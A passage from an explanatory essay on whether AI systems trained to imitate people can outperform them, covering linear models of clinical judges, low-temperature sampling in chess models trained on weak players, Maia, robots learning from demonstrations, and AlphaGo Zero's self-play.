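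### Models fitted to a judge's own decisions

Psychologists had tried this before MYCIN existed. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used judgements from 29 clinical psychologists, who had estimated from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula (a weighted sum, like Samuel's board scores) to that person's judgements, without using the patients' real diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses and the formulas had a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The gain was small, but most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

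The lens equation, which psychologists worked out in the 1960s, explains how this can happen. Let *Y* be the true outcome and *J* the judgement, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then the average of *Y* × *J*. Now fit two linear formulas to the same cues, which here are the test scores. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the judgement:

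- *Y* = *Y*′ + *e*, where *Y*′ is the formula's prediction and *e* is what it misses
- *J* = *J*′ + *d*, where *J*′ is the model of the judge and *d* is the judge's departure from it

Fitting the formulas by least squares leaves *e* and *d* uncorrelated with the cues, and so with *Y*′ and *J*′. When we multiply out *Y* × *J* and take the average, only the averages of *Y*′ × *J*′ and *e* × *d* remain.

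Three numbers determine the first term. *Re* is the correlation between *Y* and *Y*′, which measures how well a linear formula can predict the outcome. *Rs* is the correlation between *J* and *J*′, which measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule. With this scaling, *Re* and *Rs* are also the standard deviations of *Y*′ and *J*′. *G* is the correlation between *Y*′ and *J*′, which measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones. The average of *Y*′ × *J*′ is therefore *G* × *Re* × *Rs*. If the judge's departures from the linear rule are uncorrelated with the outcome formula's errors, the other term is zero and the judge's accuracy equals this product.

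The model of the judge has no departures. Its correlation with the outcome is the same product divided by its own standard deviation, *Rs*, which leaves *G* × *Re*. Since *Rs* is below 1 for any real judge, the model is more accurate. With *G* at 0.9, *Re* at 0.6 and *Rs* at 0.7, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. The model's is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It uses the weights implied by the judge's decisions, but doesn't have the judge's bad days. (Training on many people can remove noise in a similar way, as the chess model suggests.)

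This fails when the judge's departures carry real information. The psychologist Paul Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. A judge may also be following a sound rule that isn't linear, such as treating two symptoms as alarming only when they occur together. This also lowers *Rs*, even though the judge isn't being careless.

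To include such cases, we keep the second term, which is *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²). *C* is the correlation between the judge's departures and what the outcome formula misses. In the example, the two square roots are about 0.80 and 0.71, so the term adds about 0.57 × *C* to the judge's accuracy. Without this term, the judge's accuracy is 0.16 below the model's, so the judge beats the model only if *C* is above about 0.28.

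In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) replaced the judges' weights with random ones but kept the direction of each cue, so that a better test score, for example, always counted in a candidate's favour. On Goldberg's data, the random formulas had an average correlation of 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. In predicting how faculty would later rate graduate students, the judges averaged 0.19, the models of the judges 0.25 and the random formulas 0.39. Much of the useful human contribution was knowing which cues to look at and the direction of each, so the models' success doesn't show that they had captured an expert's fine sense of how much each cue matters.

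Later reviews support the main finding. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, analysed lens-equation results from 249 task settings in 86 articles and found that replacing judges with their linear models improved accuracy on average. Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann (2016) reached the same conclusion in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. They found a larger advantage when the outcome was an objective fact than when it was a test score or someone's opinion, and no clear evidence that the advantage depended on whether the judges were novices or experts.

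These simple formulas outperformed experts decades before computers could recognise a cat in a photograph. Cunningham suggests this is because the formulas used only a few cues at a time, while a photograph consists of a very large number of values, and methods that learn well from so many values are recent. In the clinical studies, people had also reduced each patient to a short list of scores before applying any formula.

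## A chess model trained only on weaker players

The formulas that outperformed clinical psychologists each imitated one person, using a short list of test scores. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their chess models on games by a huge number of players, without telling it which features of a position matter. The models read each game as a string of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They never received a picture of the board or the rules. They weren't given player ratings either, so nothing marked which moves came from better players.

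Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model that imitates several experts scores higher than the best of them. They count anyone whose moves are in the data as an expert, including weak players.

### Why plain imitation can't beat the best player

Their theory treats each player as a set of probabilities. In position *x*, player *i* makes move *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). For each position in the data, one of the *k* players, chosen at random, supplies the move. The cross-entropy penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each move occurs. With unlimited data and a network that can fit anything, the model therefore learns the average of the players' probabilities:

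*f*(*y*|*x*) = [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + *f*₂(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)] / *k*

A reward measures how good a move is, for example by the chance of winning after it. A player's score, *R*, is their average reward over the test positions. Transcendence means *R*(*f*) is higher than each of *R*(*f*₁), …, *R*(*f*ₖ).

A model that picks moves with the probabilities it has learned can't do better on average than the best player it was trained on. Picking a move from the average of the players' probabilities is the same as choosing a player at random and letting that person move. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the players' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's. If three players' moves give them average winning chances of 40%, 45% and 50%, the model's average chance is 45%.

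So the ceiling claim is a theorem for this kind of imitation. But the theorem requires every player to be equally likely to supply the move in every position, and the model to use its probabilities exactly as learned. The chess experiment drops the second condition.

### How a lower temperature changes the result

A model like this gives a probability for every option, and a separate rule then picks one. That rule has a setting called sampling temperature, written τ. Before picking, the rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

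Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, giving 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing each by their total, 0.0722, gives new probabilities of about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the first move almost every time.

If the first move gives a 60% chance of winning and the other two give 40%, the model's overall chance is 50% at a temperature of 1 and about 57% at 0.25. The model already gave the best move the highest probability, and the lower temperature makes it play that move more often without learning anything more about chess.

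Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players, though the right move only needs more votes than any other single move. For example, two players might each find the right move 45% of the time and blunder the other 55%, one with the rook and the other with the queen. Averaged over both players, the right move has a probability of 45% and each blunder has 27.5%, so a model that learns this average plays the right move at a very low temperature.

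They prove that if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert, then sampling at any sufficiently low temperature does too. They also give two cases in which choosing the most probable answer is sure to beat the best expert. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random, which is close to what happened with the models of individual judges. In the other, each expert is right within their own area and guesses at random outside it. With four such experts and ten possible moves, the one who knows the position gives the right move a probability of 1, and the other three give every move 0.1. The right move then averages 0.325 and each of the others 0.075, because the three who don't know the answer spread their guesses evenly.

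This assumes that different players make different mistakes. If most players share a mistake, a low temperature makes the model play worse. Suppose the move with probability 0.5 is a tempting blunder and the good move is the one with 0.3. At a temperature of 0.25, the model blunders 87% of the time and plays the good move only 11% of the time, compared with 30% for the people it learned from. If the good move wins 60% of the time and the others 40%, the model's chance of winning falls from 46% to about 42%.

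In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues show a position in which the pawn move b6 is tempting but wrong. Their models, which predict the moves of players at different ratings, indicate that people stop choosing b6 at a rating of around 1500. A model trained only on weaker players would probably play b6 nearly every time when sampled at a low temperature. Whether a model sampled this way plays better than the players it learned from therefore depends on how many mistakes those players have in common, which theory can't determine.

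### What happened in the chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess website, from January to October 2023. They made three smaller sets by capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a 50-million-parameter network on each. Many of the players in the set capped at 1000 were rated below that.

Each model played 100 test games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at each of three strength settings. Stockfish's own Lichess ratings at those settings, worked out beforehand, were about 1550, 1840 and 2140. The models could propose illegal moves, but a model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

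At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues put the first at about 1450.) A chess player rated 500 points above an opponent would normally score around 95%. These two models beat the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model, capped at 1500, didn't improve on its data.

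Zhang and colleagues then looked at where the gains came from. They took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish setting. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | How often the model chose Stockfish's top move |
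|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain was only about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mostly from relatively large gains in a small number of positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. In one of their examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move but one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model becomes more likely to choose that one move.

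In the theory, every player has an opinion about every position, but in the experiment's data, most middle-game positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the model can't take a vote among several players' moves. It has to estimate what players would do there from other positions. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations group games partly by who is winning, which is indirect evidence that it can make useful comparisons between positions.

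### Why the third model didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues think the third model's data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes many random errors, so removing the errors gives a rating of 1500. But removing random errors from the play of someone rated 1500 may not give a rating of 2000, because a player rated 2000 knows things that the weaker player doesn't.

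To test this, they measured how varied people's moves were in common positions (those with more than 100 recorded moves in a sample of a million games). They used entropy, which is zero if everyone makes the same move and highest if all the moves are equally popular. As they had expected, moves were most varied in the set capped at 1000 and least varied in the set capped at 1500.

This is suggestive, but it rests on three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. All three models were also the same size and played without the board position as input, and the two that improved both stopped at about 1500. A simpler explanation is that a network of this size can't play better than that under these conditions, whatever its data. Training a much larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

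The researchers also tested low temperatures outside chess. Language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages better as the temperature fell. This shows that the models' most probable answers are better than their random ones, but it doesn't show transcendence, because the researchers didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

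Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't, or that it can do new kinds of abstract reasoning. That seems right given the chess evidence, since every good move the 1000 model made could have been one that many weak players would sometimes find, even though none of them could play that well on every move.

### Combining people who know different things

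Voting works poorly when only a few members of a group know the subject and the rest share the same misconception. Abreu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the chess study, therefore distinguish three ways an imitator can beat its sources. They call the voting effect skill denoising. Skill selection means giving the answer of whoever knows the subject. Skill generalisation means combining facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

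Selection works because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each gets 60% on an equal mix of the two. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that reproduces the average also gets 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both fields, which is higher than either person's overall score and requires no change in temperature.

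This doesn't contradict the theorem about plain imitation, which assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. The gain becomes a loss if people write mostly about what they don't know. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each write only 20% of the text in their own field, the model scores 42%, worse than either of them. Cunningham makes the same point about conspiracy theories and pseudosciences, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate.

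Generalisation needs an assumption about how facts fit together. The invented rents below illustrate Cunningham's algebraic example. Two letting agents both know that a flat with a balcony and a parking space rents for 1,000 a month. One also knows it would rent for 900 without the balcony, and the other knows it would rent for 850 without the parking space. Neither agent knows what it would rent for if it had neither feature. A model that learned from both agents can subtract 100 and 150 from 1,000 to get 750. This is right only if the two features add to the rent separately, and nothing the model learned from the agents shows that they do.

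Abreu and colleagues tested all three effects with simulated experts. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could have seen the facts already. Each expert knew some of the facts, had false beliefs about others, and wrote short paragraphs. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a given share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The gain at temperature zero is large because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer, while the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones.

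To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a few areas to know well. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose further as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

Generalisation was much harder. The questions joined two facts from different experts. For example, a question might ask who founded a person's birthplace, when one expert knew where the person was born and another knew who founded that town. The model had learned almost all the single facts, and it had been trained on 80,000 examples of joined facts within one expert's area. It still answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, while simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right kind, got 20%. Rephrasing the paragraphs about single facts in different ways raised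 the model's score to 37%.

The model did better when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, reaching more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. Once the model has written the town's name, it only has to recall what one expert knew about the town, so the task is selection again.

These experiments show that the three effects can happen, but not how often. In the denoising test, the experts' errors were independent by design, but real people pick up errors from each other. Abreu and colleagues ask for tests in more realistic settings, and say their scheme doesn't cover what they call skill discovery.

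### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham had worked out a similar list two years earlier, with two extra entries.

| Cunningham's mechanism | How imitation gains from it | Closest match in Abreu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors cancel when many answers are combined | Denoising |
| Specialisation | People write mostly about what they know | Selection |
| Interpolation | Facts from different people combine into a new answer | Generalisation |
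| Priors | The model fits a pattern that people missed | None |
| Tacit knowledge | The model captures judgements that people can't explain | None |

Priors here are a learner's starting assumptions about which patterns are likely. Learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same observations. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on records of the night sky that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle. But if it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best prediction is the position people will actually see, which follows the cycle. The completion would then draw on a pattern that the model's direct answer left out.

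He admits he knows of no clear case of a language model doing this. But this mechanism matters more to the ceiling claim than the others do, because the new knowledge would come from the world, through people's records of it, rather than from any person. The astronomers wrote down what they saw as well as what they believed, and their understanding limited only their beliefs.

A model that has learned to predict how people react to texts can search many possible texts for the one they would find most persuasive, even if none of those people could have written it. Strictly speaking, only the learning is imitation, since the search aims for a high persuasiveness score and doesn't try to reproduce what anyone wrote.

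### Maia, which is meant to make human mistakes

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by Anderson and colleagues, describes Maia, a chess program designed to play like a person of a chosen strength, partly as a basis for teaching tools. The paper treats this as a separate goal from playing well. A program is scored on whether it predicts the move that a particular person made, so choosing a better move counts as an error.

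The team trained nine models for the first version, each on 12 million games (CSSLab, 2020). The first model learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, and the last from players rated 1900 to 1999. The models predicted up to 53% of people's moves. Of the programs designed to win, Leela matched about 43% and Stockfish about 38%.

Yet each Maia model plays better than the players it learned from. Anderson and colleagues explain that playing the 1100 model is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and colleagues studied the same effect four years later. The Maia researchers weren't looking for it, and it was a problem for them because a program meant to play like an 1100-rated player shouldn't be better than one.

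The Maia results also suggest how often players share their mistakes. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. Picking the most probable move would repeat the blunder in those positions and avoid it in the rest. *Maia-2* (2024) similarly reports that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, because people are trying to avoid mistakes and their bad moves are more random. So at least in chess, errors seem to vary enough from player to player for voting to help overall, even though many players share a good number of them.

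Some errors may look random only because the model lacks information. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also uses the time left on the clock. It predicted people's moves 1.34 percentage points more accurately than Maia-3, the version of Maia in *Chessformer* (2026), and 4.92 points more accurately when players were almost out of time. Part of this advantage may arise because Maia-3's training left out moves made under time pressure. But scrambling the time information removed most of the advantage, so the clock does help to predict people's moves.

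Maia-2 replaced the nine separate models with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. The same learned weights can produce a beginner's move or a strong player's move, depending on the rating given. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses Maia-2 to study what happens inside the network when only the rating changes for a fixed position. The project's website, Maia Chess, offers a current version that can imitate players at any rating from 600 to 2600.

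This makes it harder to say how skilled an imitator is, since one network contains many levels of skill and someone has to choose among them. It also suggests another way for a model to outperform the examples it learned from. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a model trained on recorded attempts at a task and their scores. Its users could sometimes get a higher score than any in the records by asking for one. This would not have worked for Zhang and colleagues' own chess models, which were trained without ratings.

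Maia and the chess models in Zhang's experiment were trained on almost the same target, predicting the moves people play. Maia's programs make human blunders, while Zhang's experiment produced a program much stronger than the players it learned from. The results differ mostly because the researchers kept different moves in the data, used different methods to pick a move from the program's probabilities, and counted different things as success. So knowing the training target is not enough to predict how a system will behave.

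### Robots that learn from demonstrations

A weak chess player can make any move that a strong player can, but a person teaching a robot often can't produce every movement the robot is capable of. For example, the person may have to steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time, although the arm can move along all of its axes at once. The demonstrations are slow and jerky, and a robot that imitates them will be too.

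Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, tried to get around this by having the robot learn the demonstrator's goal and ignore their method. They scored each moment in a demonstration by how close it was to the goal. The goal scores 1, and each step further back multiplies the score by a constant below 1. If the constant is 0.9, a moment ten steps before the goal scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each step is the increase in this score.

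This has an obvious problem. The best route may pass through places that no demonstrator ever went, and earlier methods gave such places a score near zero, which kept the robot on the demonstrated route. Li and colleagues filled in the missing scores. When the robot's own path leaves familiar territory and later returns to it, the places in between get scores that rise smoothly from one end to the other. (The network checks how familiar a place is by making several predictions with random parts of itself switched off. If the predictions agree, it treats the place as familiar.)

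Suppose a demonstrator reaches the goal in ten steps by going along the top of a grid and then down the side. The start has a score of 0.35 and the goal has a score of 1. The robot tries going diagonally and gets there in five steps. The places it passes through now get scores of 0.43, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.81, so each diagonal step earns more than a step along the demonstrated route did at the same point. In a test with a similar grid, only their method found the diagonal.

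A real robot arm took 12 seconds to pick up an object with the new method and 100 seconds with plain imitation. In a simulated maze where the demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, the robot always reached the goal with the new method, but only 12% of the time with plain imitation.

This is a clear case of a robot outperforming its demonstrations. It's weaker evidence that a robot can outperform a skilled person, because the joystick limited the demonstrators, and someone using their own hand could pick up an object in much less than 12 seconds. The robot learned by trial and error, so this isn't pure imitation. The method needs a clear end state, so it wouldn't suit a task such as keeping a room tidy. People still decided what the robot should achieve, which fits the scope claim.

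A robot can start from a few human demonstrations, try the task many times and train on the attempts that worked too. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, tested this method on seven tasks, two of them with real robots. Training on the robot's own successes improved its performance by about 10 to 20% on average, and the improvement usually levelled off. Adding a few more human demonstrations generally helped more, even compared with ten times as much data from the robot.

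Getting the robot to practise alone also took a lot of human work. Mirchandani and colleagues first wanted it to fold socks, but they couldn't build a reliable automatic check for whether a sock was properly folded, so they had it hang up an oven mitt instead. The robot's success rate fell over several hundred attempts, apparently because the mitt was slowly losing its shape, and recovered after the mitt went unused for a few hours. The mitt got stuck or fell out of reach about once in every 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it. In the end they used rigid objects.

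The small gains make sense, because a robot that trains on its own successes mostly sees more of what it can already do, and it can't combine the different knowledge of a group of people. Li and colleagues' robot, by contrast, had a reward that could score a better route higher than the old one, and it practised in a simulator, where nothing wears out or falls off the table.

Mirchandani and colleagues trained their robots from scratch on one task at a time, so a robot that starts from a large pretrained model might gain more from practice. In their tests, the most useful new data came from people demonstrating the task from starting positions where the robot had failed. Letting the robot practise more from those positions did no better than letting it practise from random ones.

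## Go and Diplomacy, learned with and without human games

Mirchandani and colleagues' robots improved only a little by practising on their own. Programs that play Go have improved far more this way, from random moves to a level above the best human players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Samuel listed the features of a good checkers position, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that no scientist could find rules of thumb that worked for Go. Programs had to learn how to judge a position, either from records of human games or by playing against themselves.

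DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built Go programs that learned with human examples and others that learned without them, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. A similar comparison in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, has a different result.

### AlphaGo, which began with human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaGo, the earliest of these programs, had two neural networks. The policy network gave a probability for every possible move. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. The value network estimated which side would win, which it learned from games the policy network played against itself. To choose a move, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations. It also played quick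 simulated games, called rollouts, to the end.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. All of these programs began by imitating people, and this didn't keep them at a human level. They could still have picked up human habits that a program trained without human games would avoid.

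### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero's network started with random settings, so at first it played random moves. The network takes in the current board, the previous seven boards and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability for playing at each of the 361 points on the board and for passing, and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current board and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to a running average for every move along the line. To decide which move to follow, the program takes each move's average value so far and adds a bonus:

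bonus = *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

*P* is the network's probability for the move, and *c* is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The bonus is large for moves with a high *P* that the search has rarely tried. Here is an invented position with three reasonable moves, after 100 simulations with *c* set to 1.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
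|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but the positions after B have turned out better, so the next simulation follows B. Suppose that by the end the program has followed A 400 times, B 1,120 times and C 80 times. Dividing by 1,600 gives the search's probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5% for the three moves. For the first 30 moves of a practice game, the program picks its move at random with these probabilities, so that it reaches a variety of positions. After that, it always plays the move it followed most often in the search.

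When the game ends, the rules determine who won, and the network learns from the game's positions. Training mainly reduces two penalties. The first is the same cross-entropy penalty as for the chess models, except that the network now imitates the search instead of a person. In the example, this penalty is about 1.09 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.75 if they matched the search's. The second is the squared difference between the network's value for the position and the game's result, where a win counts as 1. If the network gave the position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, this penalty is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

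The network learns to predict right away which moves the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better predictions and finds still better moves, which the network then learns to predict. No person has to say which moves are good, because the search examines the positions they lead to, and the rules give the exact result whenever a line of play reaches the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero also doesn't need a fixed feature like the one that kept Samuel's program aimed at winning checkers, because its value estimates are trained to match who actually won.

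Silver and colleagues added two safeguards. They mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current board, so the program would sometimes try moves it wrongly rated as bad. They also made each new network play 400 games against the best one so far, and used the new network to produce more practice games only if it won more than 55% of them.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against that version under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, using four of Google's specialised AI chips to its opponent's 48.

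Over those three days, the program found much of what people know about Go, but in a different order. After three hours, it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, it was playing for territory and influence. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It took much longer to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that people learn early on.

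### Predicting human moves and playing well

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server. On professional games, this human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But when each network guided a search, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

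As with the Maia chess programs, the network that better predicted human moves was the weaker player. The self-play network had not been trained on human games, but it still chose the same move as the professionals about half the time, presumably because many positions have a move that any strong player would find.

It is less clear which network better predicted who won the professional games. The paper's text says the human-trained one did, but a table lists a smaller error for the self-play network, 0.177 compared with 0.207. The comparison isn't quite fair in any case, because Silver and colleagues gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training the network on human games, to stop it from memorising them.

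The human-trained network is also a weak example of learning from people, since it learned from amateur games and wasn't trained further through self-play. AlphaGo Master is a stronger example, because it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, beat Master by 89 games to 11. This doesn't prove that the human games held Master back, because Master also used rollouts and human-designed features. Master had already beaten the best professionals 60–0, so if starting from human games did make it weaker, it was still stronger than any person had ever been.

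### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it did use human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list what someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game:

- the exact rules, which the search uses to find legal moves and work out the resulting positions
- a scoring method that works even when players stop before settling all the boundaries, as the usual human methods do not
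- the 19-by-19 layout of the board, which the network's design matches
- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board, or swapping the colours, leaves the game essentially the same

This list contains no advice about how to play. It even leaves out a rule, standard in all earlier Go programs, that stops a player from filling in the small empty spaces that keep its own stones alive.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, didn't use the symmetries of the Go board, yet it was slightly stronger, according to *Learning to Play*. The same design also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and became stronger than the best existing programs for both. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the chess program Stockfish examined 70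 million. AlphaZero must have judged positions, or chosen which ones to examine, much better than Stockfish.

People also designed the network and the search, and their choices greatly affected how well the program played. Silver and colleagues compared network designs by training each on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo's older type of network with a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 rating points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned by self-play but reached only a weak amateur level, so self-play alone isn't enough to produce a strong player.

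Bryson's point that people engineer these systems is therefore correct here, but they engineered a good learner and didn't need to be good at Go themselves. The ceiling claim barely applies, since the program didn't learn from anyone's play. The scope claim still holds, because the program could do only what the rules of a game defined.

### Whether experience can replace human data

AlphaGo Zero fits a pattern that Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described two years later in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have ended up working far better than the alternatives. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most researchers work as though they will always have the same amount. They build in their own knowledge because it helps sooner, and general methods then outperform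 theirs as computation gets cheaper.

The roboticist Brooks replied to Sutton's essay a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He linked Sutton's view to newcomers to AI who would rather design learning networks and add huge amounts of computing power than design a structure specialised for the problem. AlphaGo Zero gives some support to both sides. Its builders left out all advice on strategy, as Sutton would recommend, but they built the network for a grid and gained about 1,200 rating points from better network designs.

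In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems can become competent at a wide range of tasks by imitating people, but that imitation alone probably can't make them superhuman at many important ones. They say that AI developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that human data can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet.

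Silver and Sutton also argue that a system which imitates human thinking will inherit its mistakes. A system trained on the best thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the best thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same. Such systems would need data that improves as they improve, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

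The argument about undiscovered theorems is persuasive if a system can only repeat what people have concluded, but weaker if it can also find patterns in human records that nobody has noticed, as in Cunningham's example of Venus. Silver and Sutton also say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no figures.

One objection is that Go is unusually easy to practise. A computer can simulate it perfectly, every game has a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days. Most of what people want from AI has neither an exact simulator nor an agreed score. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the bitter lesson that general methods and more computation keep winning, but similarly asks which problems are enough like search and learning for this to continue.

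Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They answer that the world is full of things to measure, such as exam results, heart rates, energy use and the strength of a material. For example, a user could ask to get fitter, and a separate neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust it if the user was unhappy with the results. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning by trial and error.

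They add that AI systems can now run code and operate computers, which gives them far more to learn from than a conversation does. A system could also build a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, and use it to plan.

Silver and Sutton explain where rewards might come from better than they explain where millions of attempts would come from. A fitness assistant that has to wait three months to see whether its advice worked can't make 4.9 million attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, and the oven mitt in Mirchandani's experiment wore out after a few hundred. Many users could provide experience at the same time, and a world model could provide simulated experience, but a learned model can be wrong in ways that the rules of Go can't. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials can't finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. Their case is strongest for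 problems where a computer can quickly check the result of an attempt.

### Why self-play wasn't enough for Diplomacy

Diplomacy has an exact simulator and a clear score, so the objection about simulators doesn't apply to it. Self-play from scratch still had trouble with the game, for a reason that doesn't arise in Go.

In Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who gets 18 wins. Each turn, all the players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, stay where it is, or support another unit, including another player's. Attacks often need support, so players can hardly win without temporary allies. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%.

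In Diplomacy, players normally negotiate before each turn. Researchers began with a version called no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

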